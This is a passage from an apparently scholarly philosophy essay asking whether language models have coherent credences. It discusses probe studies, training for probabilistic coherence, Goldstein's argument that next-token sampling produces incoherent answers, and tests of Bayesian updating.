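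A more useful test is how well a readout predicts the model's other responses. Smolin and Wilder compare predictions from one stated probability with predictions from the belief they infer from many responses. The stated probability recovers over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive power in the best models, but is a much poorer summary in weak ones. This result is a reason to take the best models' stated probabilities seriously, though it doesn't show which of Qwen3.8-27B's readouts is better.

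Some apparent incoherence comes from faulty measurement. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) read token probabilities from four small open-weight models, using questions in Russian and English, and found three faults in his method. A Cyrillic letter that stood for one answer was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. One model's reasoning template took up the token position where he was reading the answer. A format with numbered options gave results almost unrelated to the other formats' results.

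The two formats he considered valid, yes or no in Russian and true or false in English, still gave different probabilities for the same claims. The average difference was about 0.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 7 billion. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But its median incoherence was 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on which of two rivers is longer, and the worst possible score for a pair is 0.5. To score that badly, a model has to give probabilities near 1 to both a claim and its negation, near 0 to both, or near 1 to a claim in one format and near 0 in the other.

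A defender of the disqualification argument therefore has to say which readout counts. If any incoherent readout were enough, people would be disqualified too. A psychologist could measure a woman's confidence by how quickly she says yes and get numbers that violate the rules of probability, but that would be no reason to think she has no credences.

### What probes find

A probe reads the activations instead of the answer. In 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Collin Burns and three co-authors, introduced a probe whose training relies on coherence. The method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

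1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Remove the difference that the words "yes" and "no" make by themselves.
4. Train a simple classifier that turns the activations for the "yes" text into a probability a, and those for the "no" text into a probability b, so that (a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)² is as small as possible on average.

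Nobody tells the classifier which answers are right. The first term penalises violations of the complement rule. The second is there because a classifier that always answered 0.5 would satisfy that rule, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains. The two terms work out as follows for some possible outputs:

| Outputs for "yes" and "no" | Incoherence term | Indecision term | Total penalty |
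|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Coherent outputs from this probe are weak evidence that the model has coherent credences, because the probe is trained to produce coherent outputs. The outputs are also a poor measure of uncertainty. In May, the most sensible credences about the bridge might be 0.55 and 0.45, but the training pushes the probe towards 0.95 and 0.05, or 0.05 and 0.95, whatever the evidence.

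Since those two pairs have the same penalty, the method cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. Rules about more than two claims remove this ambiguity. Replacing every probability in a coherent set with 1 minus that probability preserves the complement rule, but it gives each conjunction at least as high a number as either of its parts. Hess and Levine propose training probes on many related claims at once, so that the outputs also have to satisfy the rules for "and" and "or". They would look for beliefs among the functions of a model's activations that obey the laws of probability. They also suggest using probes at several layers, because they suspect that a model's beliefs arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict.

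More rules would exclude more false candidates, but not all of them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that after the most prominent difference between the two texts is removed, the next most prominent one may not be the model's knowledge. A record of someone else's opinions could also satisfy every rule.

A researcher can instead train a probe on statements labelled true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built this way. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about as good as guessing, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found some feature that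 accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the models rather than the probes. They trained four simple kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations of those statements in eight models from the Llama family. They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes failed on all six topics in the weakest models, did better than guessing on four topics in mid-range models, and succeeded on all six in the most capable model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions, though they did worse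 with disjunctions on three topics.

To check that the pattern came from the model and not from the probes, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained new probes on statements about animals. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas probes on the trained model scored a perfect 1.0. So capable models seem to carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the statement is negated, and the earlier failure doesn't apply to every model.

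But a probe can do well on this test without being coherent, because the measure depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true affirmative statement, 0.7 to every false one, 0.6 to every true negation and 0.4 to every false negation. It ranks the statements perfectly within each group, so it would get the highest possible mark. Yet the scores for each statement and its negation add up to 1.3 instead of 1, and every false affirmative statement scores higher than its true negation. The test on conjunctions has the same limit, because it compares true conjunctions with false ones and can't show whether a conjunction scored higher than one of its parts.

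It is also unclear what a probe's probability represents. One of the four kinds of probe measures only which side of a boundary the activations are on and how far they are from it. Bao and colleagues converted that distance into a probability by fitting a curve to labelled statements. If the curve is accurate, an output of 0.7 means that about 70 percent of statements with similar activations are true. An observer who sees the activations can use this to decide how confident to be in the statement, but the model's own confidence may be different. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring someone's beliefs from a brain scan. A neurologist might be 70 percent sure, from a scan, that a patient believes the bridge will reopen, while the patient has no doubt that it will.

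Keeling and Street add that a probe could succeed even if the model had no belief-like states. If the model had something like desires about claims, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses probes with three classes, true, false and neither, and interprets them as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. This distinguishes having no opinion from thinking a claim false. It also allows for false beliefs, because the classification depends on the probe's output rather than on whether the claim is true. But the probability attached to each output still comes from the probe. The evidence for a credence would be stronger if small changes to the activations, in the direction the probe had found, made the model correspondingly more or less ready to rely on the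 claim.

### Coherence from outside

Arithmetic alone can make incoherent numbers coherent. Dividing 0.7 and 0.6 by their total of 1.3 gives 0.538 and 0.462, while moving to the nearest coherent pair by squared distance gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both results satisfy the axioms, and neither calculation uses any information about the bridge. The same arithmetic would work if 0.7 and 0.6 came from two rolls of a ten-sided die, and a die has no beliefs, so coherence is not sufficient for credence.

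Dragonevskiy tried the nearest-set method on a model's token probabilities for 412 real-world claims. The share of probabilities on the correct side of one half rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent when claims were reconciled with their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent when two wordings of a claim were made to agree. This fall is consistent with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score however things turn out. Suppose a true claim gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Replacing both with 0.375 improves the total score from 0.84 to 0.78, where lower is better, but puts both probabilities on the wrong side of one half, where before only one was.

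Corrections of this kind don't change the model, so it will give the same incoherent answers next time. Dragonevskiy instead changes the model itself, by training it towards what he calls understanding. By his definition, a model has understanding, for a given vocabulary, if no simple set of bets against its probabilities guarantees a profit above some small limit. In his first training experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to label real-world facts as true or false. In half of the runs, training also penalized the model by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from a claim and its negation, or from one claim in two formats.

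The penalty made the model more coherent, reducing the typical guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation to 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 in the runs without it. But two of the four runs with the penalty lost accuracy as they became coherent, and did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but did not track the facts. Another run was coherent and as accurate as the runs without the penalty. A test of coherence could not have distinguished this informative model from the uninformative ones.

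He then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth he knew, and ran ten models with both penalties and ten with neither. These are the averages, with the original model for comparison:

| Measure | Original model | Fact training only | Fact training and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit, one claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
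| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs with both penalties avoided collapse by the standard he had set in advance. Training on facts alone made the model more accurate and, if anything, less coherent, so knowledge can also improve without coherence improving. Runs with the Brier penalty but no betting penalty reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not improve agreement between formats (0.137), which required the betting penalty. The reduction in profit makes sense because the Brier penalty teaches the model that a false claim has a true negation.

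A model can have a low incoherence score without weighing any evidence, because probabilities near 0 and 1 easily satisfy many of the rules. Among the larger, untrained models, the one with 7 billion parameters had a median incoherence of 0.0001 across questions about negations, rewordings, conjunctions and chains of comparisons. It was also nearly certain on almost every question, including those about invented people and things, on which it could have had no information. Dragonevskiy calls this "confident degeneration". SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, was less coherent, with a median of 0.019, but it behaves more like something with credences because it was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones.

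Coherence shouldn't be dismissed just because it was trained in. A teacher can show a student that 0.7 and 0.6 can't both be right, and if the student then thinks again about the bridge, the opinion she reaches is her own. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson made an early claim of this kind, that small models moved towards coherent degrees of belief by training on text the models had generated themselves. The question is whether training changes a model's opinions or only the arithmetic of its answers. Dragonevskiy himself notes that no logical bet can exploit "a coherent flat-earther". Such a person does have credences, even though they fit the evidence badly.

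Coherence is better evidence of an underlying opinion when training did not impose it. Dragonevskiy's penalties never covered triples such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C". If the first two have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the third must have at least 0.7. The average guaranteed profit on such triples was 0.0036 for the original model, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 with both penalties. He also trained a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini, with a Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" and tested it with one for "it is false that". The typical guaranteed profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for runs without the penalties. The training therefore taught the models more than a response to one phrase. It may have given them steadier opinions about the claims, but a general tendency to make related probabilities consistent would extend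 to new wordings just as well.

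## The argument that next-word prediction guarantees incoherence

Training can make a model's probabilities much more coherent, but Goldstein argues that a system that chooses its words by their token probabilities can never become fully coherent. Measurements of older models may not hold for newer ones, but this problem would be harder to avoid because the argument rests on how all such models produce text. His paper, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, is an undated manuscript that cites work from 2024, and the philosophy directory PhilPeople lists no journal for it.

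### Semantic coherence

Goldstein first assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities would be semantically coherent. Such a model in effect assigns a probability to each proposition, which determines how likely it is to give each answer, however the question is worded. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 after "Will the bridge reopen by June?", then "no" must have 0.7 after "Will the bridge stay shut until June?" Nor could the model put 0.8 on "yes" for each of two claims and 1 on "yes" for their conjunction. Replies such as "Your question is strange" may take up some of the probability, so the condition applies to the relative probabilities of assent and dissent.

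He defends the assumption with an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that reasoning with sentences leads from truths to truths only if it respects what the sentences mean. He also cites the reversal curse, in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" GPT-4 failed in this way much less often than GPT-3, so semantic coherence may improve as models grow.

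Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were far from semantically coherent, since its probabilities of "yes" for a label and for its negation added up to only 0.736 on average. This doesn't refute Goldstein, who claims that even a model with semantically coherent token probabilities will give incoherent answers. But the incoherence researchers measure in real models may have a different cause from the one he describes.

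### Three hypotheses and one answer

The problem arises even with yes-or-no answers. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. Semantic coherence then requires a probability of 0.8 for "yes" to "A or B". If the system always outputs the most likely answer (greedy selection), it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein accepts that not everyone will find this irrational, since some philosophers think that people should also assert whatever they find most likely. Someone asked about each horse in a ten-horse race might predict that each will lose, while knowing that one must win.

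His main example uses probabilities as answers. He leaves A and B abstract, but the bridge case fits them. Let A be "the bridge stays shut and there is a toll", and let B be "the bridge reopens and there is a toll", so "A or B" just means that there is a toll. The model divides its token probability among three hypotheses about how likely these claims are, and each hypothesis is coherent:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
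|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When someone asks how likely A is, the model gives "30%" a token probability of 0.4 and "10%" and "20%" 0.3 each, so greedy selection outputs 30%. It outputs 40% for B for the same reason. But P2 and P3 both give "A or B" a probability of 30%, so their weights combine and "30%" has a token probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for "70%". The answers for A and B add up to 70%, while the answer for "A or B" is 30%. The model also gives B a higher probability than "A or B", even though "A or B" must be true whenever B is. This is the familiar error of giving "p and q" a probability of 0.4 and q only 0.3.

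Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book with a prompt that sends the model to an imaginary casino. The prompt asks for the price at which the model would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true. With the same distribution over answers, the model buys tickets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sells one on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If there is a toll, it collects $100 and pays out $100. If there is none, nobody pays anything. It loses $40 either way. (A parallel argument concludes that a model's preferences between options can run in a circle.)

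Suppose a person is unsure which of the three hypotheses gives the objective chances. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, her credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, rather than the chance given by the most likely hypothesis. For A this is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 21%. For B it is 25%, and for a toll it is 46%, which is the sum of the other two.

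### The conditions

The result requires that each question be asked in a separate conversation, that there be enough uncertainty, and that the set of claims be suitable. For greedy selection, enough uncertainty means that every hypothesis has a weight below one half. If P1 had a weight of 0.55, its figure would be the most likely answer to every question, and the answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%.

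The claims are suitable if the losing hypotheses disagree about A and about B but agree with each other about "A or B". A small change can remove this agreement. If P3 gave B 15% instead of 10%, P2 and P3 would put the chance of a toll at 30% and 35%, "70%" would be the most likely answer, and the three answers would be coherent. For such cases, Goldstein adds the question of whether the likelihood of a toll is either 30% or 35%. The model would answer yes, because those two figures have a combined weight of 0.6, although its answers for A and B imply 70%.

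An uncertain model is therefore guaranteed to contradict itself on *some* questions, provided there are claims on which its hypotheses agree and disagree in the right way. Such claims plausibly exist for a model that can discuss almost anything, but its answers to a particular set of questions may still be coherent.

A system that samples its answers, as chatbots usually do, can be incoherent with less uncertainty. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on just two hypotheses, three separate answers will not all come from the same hypothesis 27 percent of the time. In Goldstein's three-hypothesis example, independently sampled answers for A, B and "A or B" add up correctly only about 17 percent of the time.

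### Where the incoherence comes from

Goldstein uses the weighted average to describe a person, but it is also the mean of the model's distribution of answers. Semantic coherence guarantees that these means are coherent, because each hypothesis satisfies P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) and so their weighted average does too. The most likely answers need not be coherent, and neither need the median answers. The medians in the example are 20%, 20% and 30%, which don't add up either. The incoherence therefore comes entirely from how the system chooses one answer from a coherent distribution.

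This matters for the disqualification argument, which works only if incoherent outputs reveal incoherent states. In Goldstein's example, the outputs are incoherent although the distribution behind them is coherent. Averaging many answers sampled at the unaltered temperature would recover 21%, 25% and 46%. At half that temperature, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them, the averages would be about 22%, 27% and 42%. The choice of temperature can therefore produce incoherence that averaging more answers won't remove.

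The mechanism also cannot explain every kind of incoherence. A hypothesis that gives p 0.7 gives not-p 0.3, so under semantic coherence the distribution of answers about not-p is a mirror image of the distribution about p. Greedy selection then always satisfies the complement rule, ties aside, but sampling can violate it. If a model gives equal weight to hypotheses on which the bridge has a 0.7 and a 0.4 chance of reopening, a quarter of the time it will answer 0.7 for reopening and 0.6 for not reopening. It will answer 0.4 and 0.3 equally often, so over many trials its answers will average 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. Cho and Koshiyama found a model whose totals for success and failure averaged 116.6 percent. That is a failure of semantic coherence, and Goldstein's argument assumes that semantic coherence holds.

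### From incoherent answers to the absence of beliefs

Goldstein does not rely on the strict view that any incoherence rules out beliefs. He grants that people are incoherent but argues that their incoherence has a different kind of explanation. An organism that maximises expected utility 95 percent of the time and chooses at random otherwise is best described as roughly maximising expected utility. A person with a few known biases is best described as maximising it except when a bias interferes. In both cases, beliefs and desires remain part of the best explanation. He thinks a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that the model outputs text according to its token probabilities. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behaviour, would then have reason to deny that models have any. Goldstein extends the worry to theories on which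 beliefs are internal sentences or bundles of typical dispositions, because these theories also imply that believers mostly follow the rules of logic.

The argument assumes that if next-word prediction explains a model's output, the model's beliefs can't also explain it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) question similar arguments for making this assumption. We can explain a woman's remark by the activity of her neurons and still accept that she made it because of what she believes. Anyone who dismisses a model's beliefs because its output has a low-level explanation must either dismiss human beliefs for the same reason or show why the cases differ.

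Goldstein would presumably answer that token probabilities predict a model's behaviour better than beliefs do, which is true for someone who already has those probabilities. But saying that a model answered "30%" because that answer had the highest token probability doesn't explain why it had the highest probability. An observer who knows only that the model follows its token probabilities can't tell in advance whether a report about the council's debts will raise its estimate of the chance of a toll, but could make a prediction by treating the model as believing that councils in debt charge tolls. Grzankowski and colleagues make this point about low-level explanations in general, which people tend to apply only after they have seen what a model did.

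A small model called Othello-GPT shows how both kinds of explanation can be true. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers trained the model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of its activations could still identify whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The model apparently predicts the next token partly by keeping track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the inference that a model trained on text must lack representations. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs also require, and they mention work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules.

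The model in Goldstein's example also fits his own description of a believer with a bias. Its token probabilities come from a coherent set of weights, and a single identifiable mechanism, greedy selection, distorts its answers. If the model samples instead, its answers resemble coherent probabilities with noise added, much as in the account of human judgment on which people imagine a few futures and count how often an event occurs. Goldstein could reasonably reply that his description requires a tendency to maximise expected utility, and that coherent weights over hypotheses don't give the model that tendency. But then the model fails to qualify as a believer because it lacks desires, not because its answers are incoherent.

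In some cases a low-level explanation does compete with a psychological one. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own. The same could be true of stated probabilities. If a model answers "70%" only because people often write that figure about bridges, we can explain its answer without saying that it is 70 percent confident. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the choice between such explanations with the choices social scientists make when they meet strange behaviour in another culture. It recommends a pragmatic approach to deciding when behaviour is irrational and when to explain it in other terms.

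### Coherence within one conversation

Goldstein considers three ways a model might escape his argument. He concedes most to the first, which appeals to the agent of the context. Within one conversation, a capable model that has given A 30% and B 40% can work out that it must give "A or B" 70%.

Other writers also locate the thinker in the conversation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) points out that a model starts a text without being committed to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled token narrows down the beliefs of the text's hypothetical author. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Goldstein himself, in the abstract of another paper on PhilPeople, argues that the agent of a single context is the right object of study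 and that there is a strong case that it has beliefs and desires. He therefore does not treat the model's incoherence across conversations as settling the question.

In the toll example, an agent of this kind would form its opinion oddly, because the order of the questions would determine its probability for a toll. Suppose the model uses greedy selection and treats each answer as settling which hypotheses remain possible. If someone asks about A first, it answers 30%, which leaves only P1, and it then gives B 40% and a toll 70%. If someone asks about the toll first, it answers 30%, which rules out P1, and its later answers come from P2 or P3. Both conversations are coherent, but the model's probability for a toll is 70% in the first and 30% in the second.

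Goldstein compares this with resolute choice, a theory on which a person makes a choice and then sticks to whatever fits it, even when she later prefers something else. He leaves open whether such a person has coherent beliefs and desires or incoherent ones whose effects her earlier choices override. In the toll example, it seems better to describe the model's credences as incoherent and overridden by its earlier answers. Nothing about the bridge favoured 70% over 30%, and the model had no settled probability for a toll until its first answer ruled out some of the hypotheses.

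Models also allow a test that is impossible with people. A researcher can copy a conversation after, say, ten exchanges about the bridge, then ask about A in one copy, B in another and "A or B" in a third. No copy contains the answers from the others, so Goldstein's argument applies again. If the first ten exchanges had raised the weight of one hypothesis above one half, greedy answers from the copies would agree. If they hadn't, the coherence in an ordinary conversation would come from the model using its earlier answers. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it had all the questions in one conversation, which fits Goldstein's concession, but that test could not show whether the model had a settled opinion or was doing careful arithmetic.

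### Coherent states inside the model

One could also respond that a model's credences lie behind its outputs, either in the token probabilities from which Hofweber and colleagues calculate credences or in the activations that probes read. Goldstein replies that these states lack the functional role of belief. A person's beliefs and desires together determine how attractive each action seems, and the person acts accordingly. In a language model, an answer's token probability determines whether the system outputs it, and there is no separate measure of how good it would be to output that answer. Token probabilities can't also serve as measures of value, because probability and value combine differently. If A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of their expected values.

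This objection is about desire, so it would apply even to a perfectly coherent model. Goldstein admits that it is not decisive, because a network could in principle contain credences and utilities that together control its token probabilities. He says that even then, the outputs would be too incoherent for those internal states to count as beliefs.

Goldstein's own thought experiment makes that reply hard to accept. He asks readers to imagine being trapped inside a language model, able to act only by setting its token probabilities. Friends outside can't work out the prisoner's beliefs from the bets the model accepts, because the bets are incoherent. But the prisoner might arrange for the first letters of the bets to spell "help". Goldstein says this prisoner is still an agent, so incoherent answers to questions about bets are compatible with having beliefs. If the friends could discover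 those beliefs by decoding the message, researchers might similarly discover a model's beliefs from something other than its stated probabilities.

It is also unclear why the prisoner has to accept losing bets. Someone who can set the token probabilities could put 0.9 on $21 when asked for a price for A, 0.9 on $25 for B and 0.9 on $46 for "A or B". Greedy selection would then give coherent prices.

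### Different token probabilities

The last escape Goldstein considers is that a model's token probabilities are either extreme or not semantically coherent. A model could break semantic coherence by treating some questions as primary. After settling on "no" for A and "no" for B, it would give "no" a probability of 1, or at least 0.51, for "A or B". Its answers would be consistent, but its token probabilities would no longer match the probabilities of the propositions. Treating simple claims as primary and compound ones as secondary would not always be enough. If A, B and C are simple claims and exactly one must be true, then denying A and B commits the model to C.

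Goldstein objects that such a model would predict text badly. If people in the training text accept A fairly often and B fairly often, they will also often accept "A or B", and a model that is certain of "no" will be wrong each time they do. Training pushes token probabilities towards accuracy, so he thinks it also pushes them roughly towards semantic coherence. He presents this as a tradeoff for researchers to test, not as a proof that such a model is impossible.

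Extreme token probabilities would also avoid the problem. People are usually certain what their own credences are, and a model might similarly weigh the hypotheses in an earlier layer, arrive at 21%, and put nearly all its token probability on that answer. Goldstein thinks training prevents this because text about likelihoods is as varied as text about anything else, so a good predictor will spread its probability across different answers. He adds that regularisation, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, discourages extreme predictions.

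These points apply best to a model trained only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further with rewards for good answers, and Goldstein considers this irrelevant because the system still outputs text according to a probability distribution. But his argument also needs that distribution to be spread out, and further training can concentrate it. Suppose developers reward forecasts by the Brier score once the outcome is known. If the chance of A is 30%, 10% or 20% with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the answer with the best expected score is 21%, and answering 30% worsens the expected score by 0.0081. By the same calculation, the best answers are 25% for B and 46% for a toll. A model that learned to maximise its expected reward perfectly would put all its probability on the best answer for each question, and its token probabilities would be semantically coherent as well as extreme.

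With greedy selection, Goldstein's condition fails as soon as one hypothesis has more than half the weight, even if the token probabilities aren't close to 1. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions. Unless the sampling settings hid the variation, most of its distributions put well over half the weight on one answer. In that case, its small remaining incoherence probably came from answers that were already inconsistent with each other, not from choosing one answer among many.

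### Reasoning before the answer

In Goldstein's example, the model produces its figure at once, but most current models can write out their reasoning first. The final figure still comes from token probabilities, but these now depend on the reasoning as well as the question. After the line "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", a competent model will put nearly all its probability on 21. Predicting the next token is then the same task as calculating an average. Grzankowski and colleagues note more generally that next-token prediction includes arithmetic and logic problems, since a text may stop just before the answer to one. So a model that predicts tokens can do what Goldstein's uncertain person does if it writes down the steps.

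Reasoning moves the random choice from the final number to the steps that lead to it, because the model still has to choose which hypotheses to list and how to weight them. In one conversation it might start with the council's debts and end at 50% for a toll. In another it might start with protests by drivers and end at 40% for B and 25% for A. The three figures would be incoherent even if the model calculated carefully both times.

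Potash's results fit this only in part. On the simpler problems that supplied every number, all routes gave nearly the same result. Some models were much less coherent when they had to choose their own numbers. But supplying the numbers didn't always make the answers coherent. Claude Haiku 5.5 still tended to rate fictional claims made up of several smaller ones higher than its other answers implied, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent incoherence was larger on problems that stated every number than on those that didn't. Longer reasoning didn't help. Reasoning can therefore produce coherent answers across separate conversations, but it doesn't guarantee them.

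### How large the incoherence has to be

In Goldstein's example, the model loses $40 on three $100 tickets, or about 13 cents per dollar staked. This is slightly more than the 12 cents that a bettor could win from the average student's judgments about Irish weather. But his conditions also allow much smaller losses. If the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the hypotheses give A and B chances of (30%, 40%), (31%, 38%) and (28%, 41%), the likeliest answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 69% for "A or B". The model then loses $1, or a third of a cent per dollar staked. Bringing the hypotheses closer together can make the loss as small as one likes.

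Most philosophers who make coherence a condition of having beliefs don't require it to be perfect, so they need to know how large the violations are and how many judgments they affect. Goldstein expects violations to be common, because next-word predictors routinely spread their probability over many continuations. He leaves the extent of the incoherence to further research and suggests building a benchmark. For theories that define belief by typical dispositions, he thinks it might be enough for models to behave coherently as often as people do.

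Potash's test, which used separate conversations, comes close to such a benchmark. He left out problems whose correct probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where even careless answers tend to be coherent. Sixty of the 90 problems described the evidence only in words. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probabilities implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by an average of 1.9. The median differences were only 0.3 and 0.5 points. The other models did worse, and even GPT-6.1 Sol showed a little persistent incoherence.

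These gaps are compatible with Goldstein's claim that some incoherence must occur, because he never says how much. But they count against the further inference that language models have no beliefs, at least for the most coherent models. An interpreter who attributes beliefs to people despite their errors can do the same for a model with a typical discrepancy of half a percentage point. She would have to examine Gemini 3.8 Flash more closely, because its average gap on the hardest verbal problems was 0.64 in log-odds, roughly the difference between 50 and 65 percent.

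## Whether incoherent probabilities still track evidence and predict choices

Suppose a language model gives 0.7 to a bridge reopening by June and 0.6 to its not reopening by then. These numbers violate the complement rule, which requires them to add up to 1. But on learning that the contractor has gone bankrupt, the model might lower the first number, raise the second and recommend a summer ferry pass. Philosophers who think that credences only have to be coherent *enough* would then have a reason to count its numbers as credences. A program that always answers 0.5 satisfies the complement rule, but its answers don't change with the evidence and don't help predict anything else it does. If a model's numbers neither respond to evidence nor help predict its choices, making them add up to 1 would not turn them into credences.

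### Responding to evidence

Bayes' theorem, which follows from the axioms and the definition of conditional probability, determines how far evidence should move a probability. For two rival claims c and d and a piece of evidence e, its odds form is

Pr(c given e) / Pr(d given e) = [Pr(e given c) / Pr(e given d)] × [Pr(c) / Pr(d)].

If the evidence is three times as likely under c as under d, the odds of c against d should triple.

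Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how closely token probabilities follow this rule. In one of their examples, the rival claims are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen and that it is William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes to read "social observers". The procedure is as follows:

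1. Compare the probabilities of the two names after "My favourite author is". Their ratio gives the prior odds.
2. Name the favourite author first, and compare how probable "social observers" is after each name. The logarithm of this ratio is the expected update.
3. Mention the social observers first, and compare the two names again. The logarithm of these new odds, minus the logarithm of the prior odds, is the observed update.
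4. Do this for 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and preceding conversation, and calculate the correlation between expected and observed updates. This correlation is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families tested, all trained only to predict text. The slope is how much the observed update rises, on average, for each unit increase in the expected update. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

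| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 74% and 75% |
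| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But every model changed its probabilities too little. With a slope of 0.482, evidence that should triple the odds multiplies them by only about 1.7. All of these models therefore violated Bayes' theorem, although each changed its probabilities in the right direction much more often than not.

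Despite its name, the coefficient measures how well a model tracks evidence, not whether its probabilities are coherent. A model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The coefficient also uses only ratios, so the probabilities can add up to anything. Suppose a model gives p and not-p probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, then sees evidence three times as likely under p as under not-p and changes them to 0.7 and 0.2. The first pair adds up to 1.3 and the second to 0.9, but the update is perfect by this measure because the ratio has tripled, from 7:6 to 7:2. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a measure of error would give a perfect score to a model that treats every token as equally likely.

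On their conference poster, Imran and colleagues write that the results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of text without understanding. That seems too strong, because Bayes' theorem holds for frequencies as well as for degrees of belief. If people who admire Austen often mention social observers, whichever sentence they write first, an accurate record of those frequencies will produce a high coefficient. The speaker is also invented, so there is no fact about their favourite author for the model to have an opinion on.

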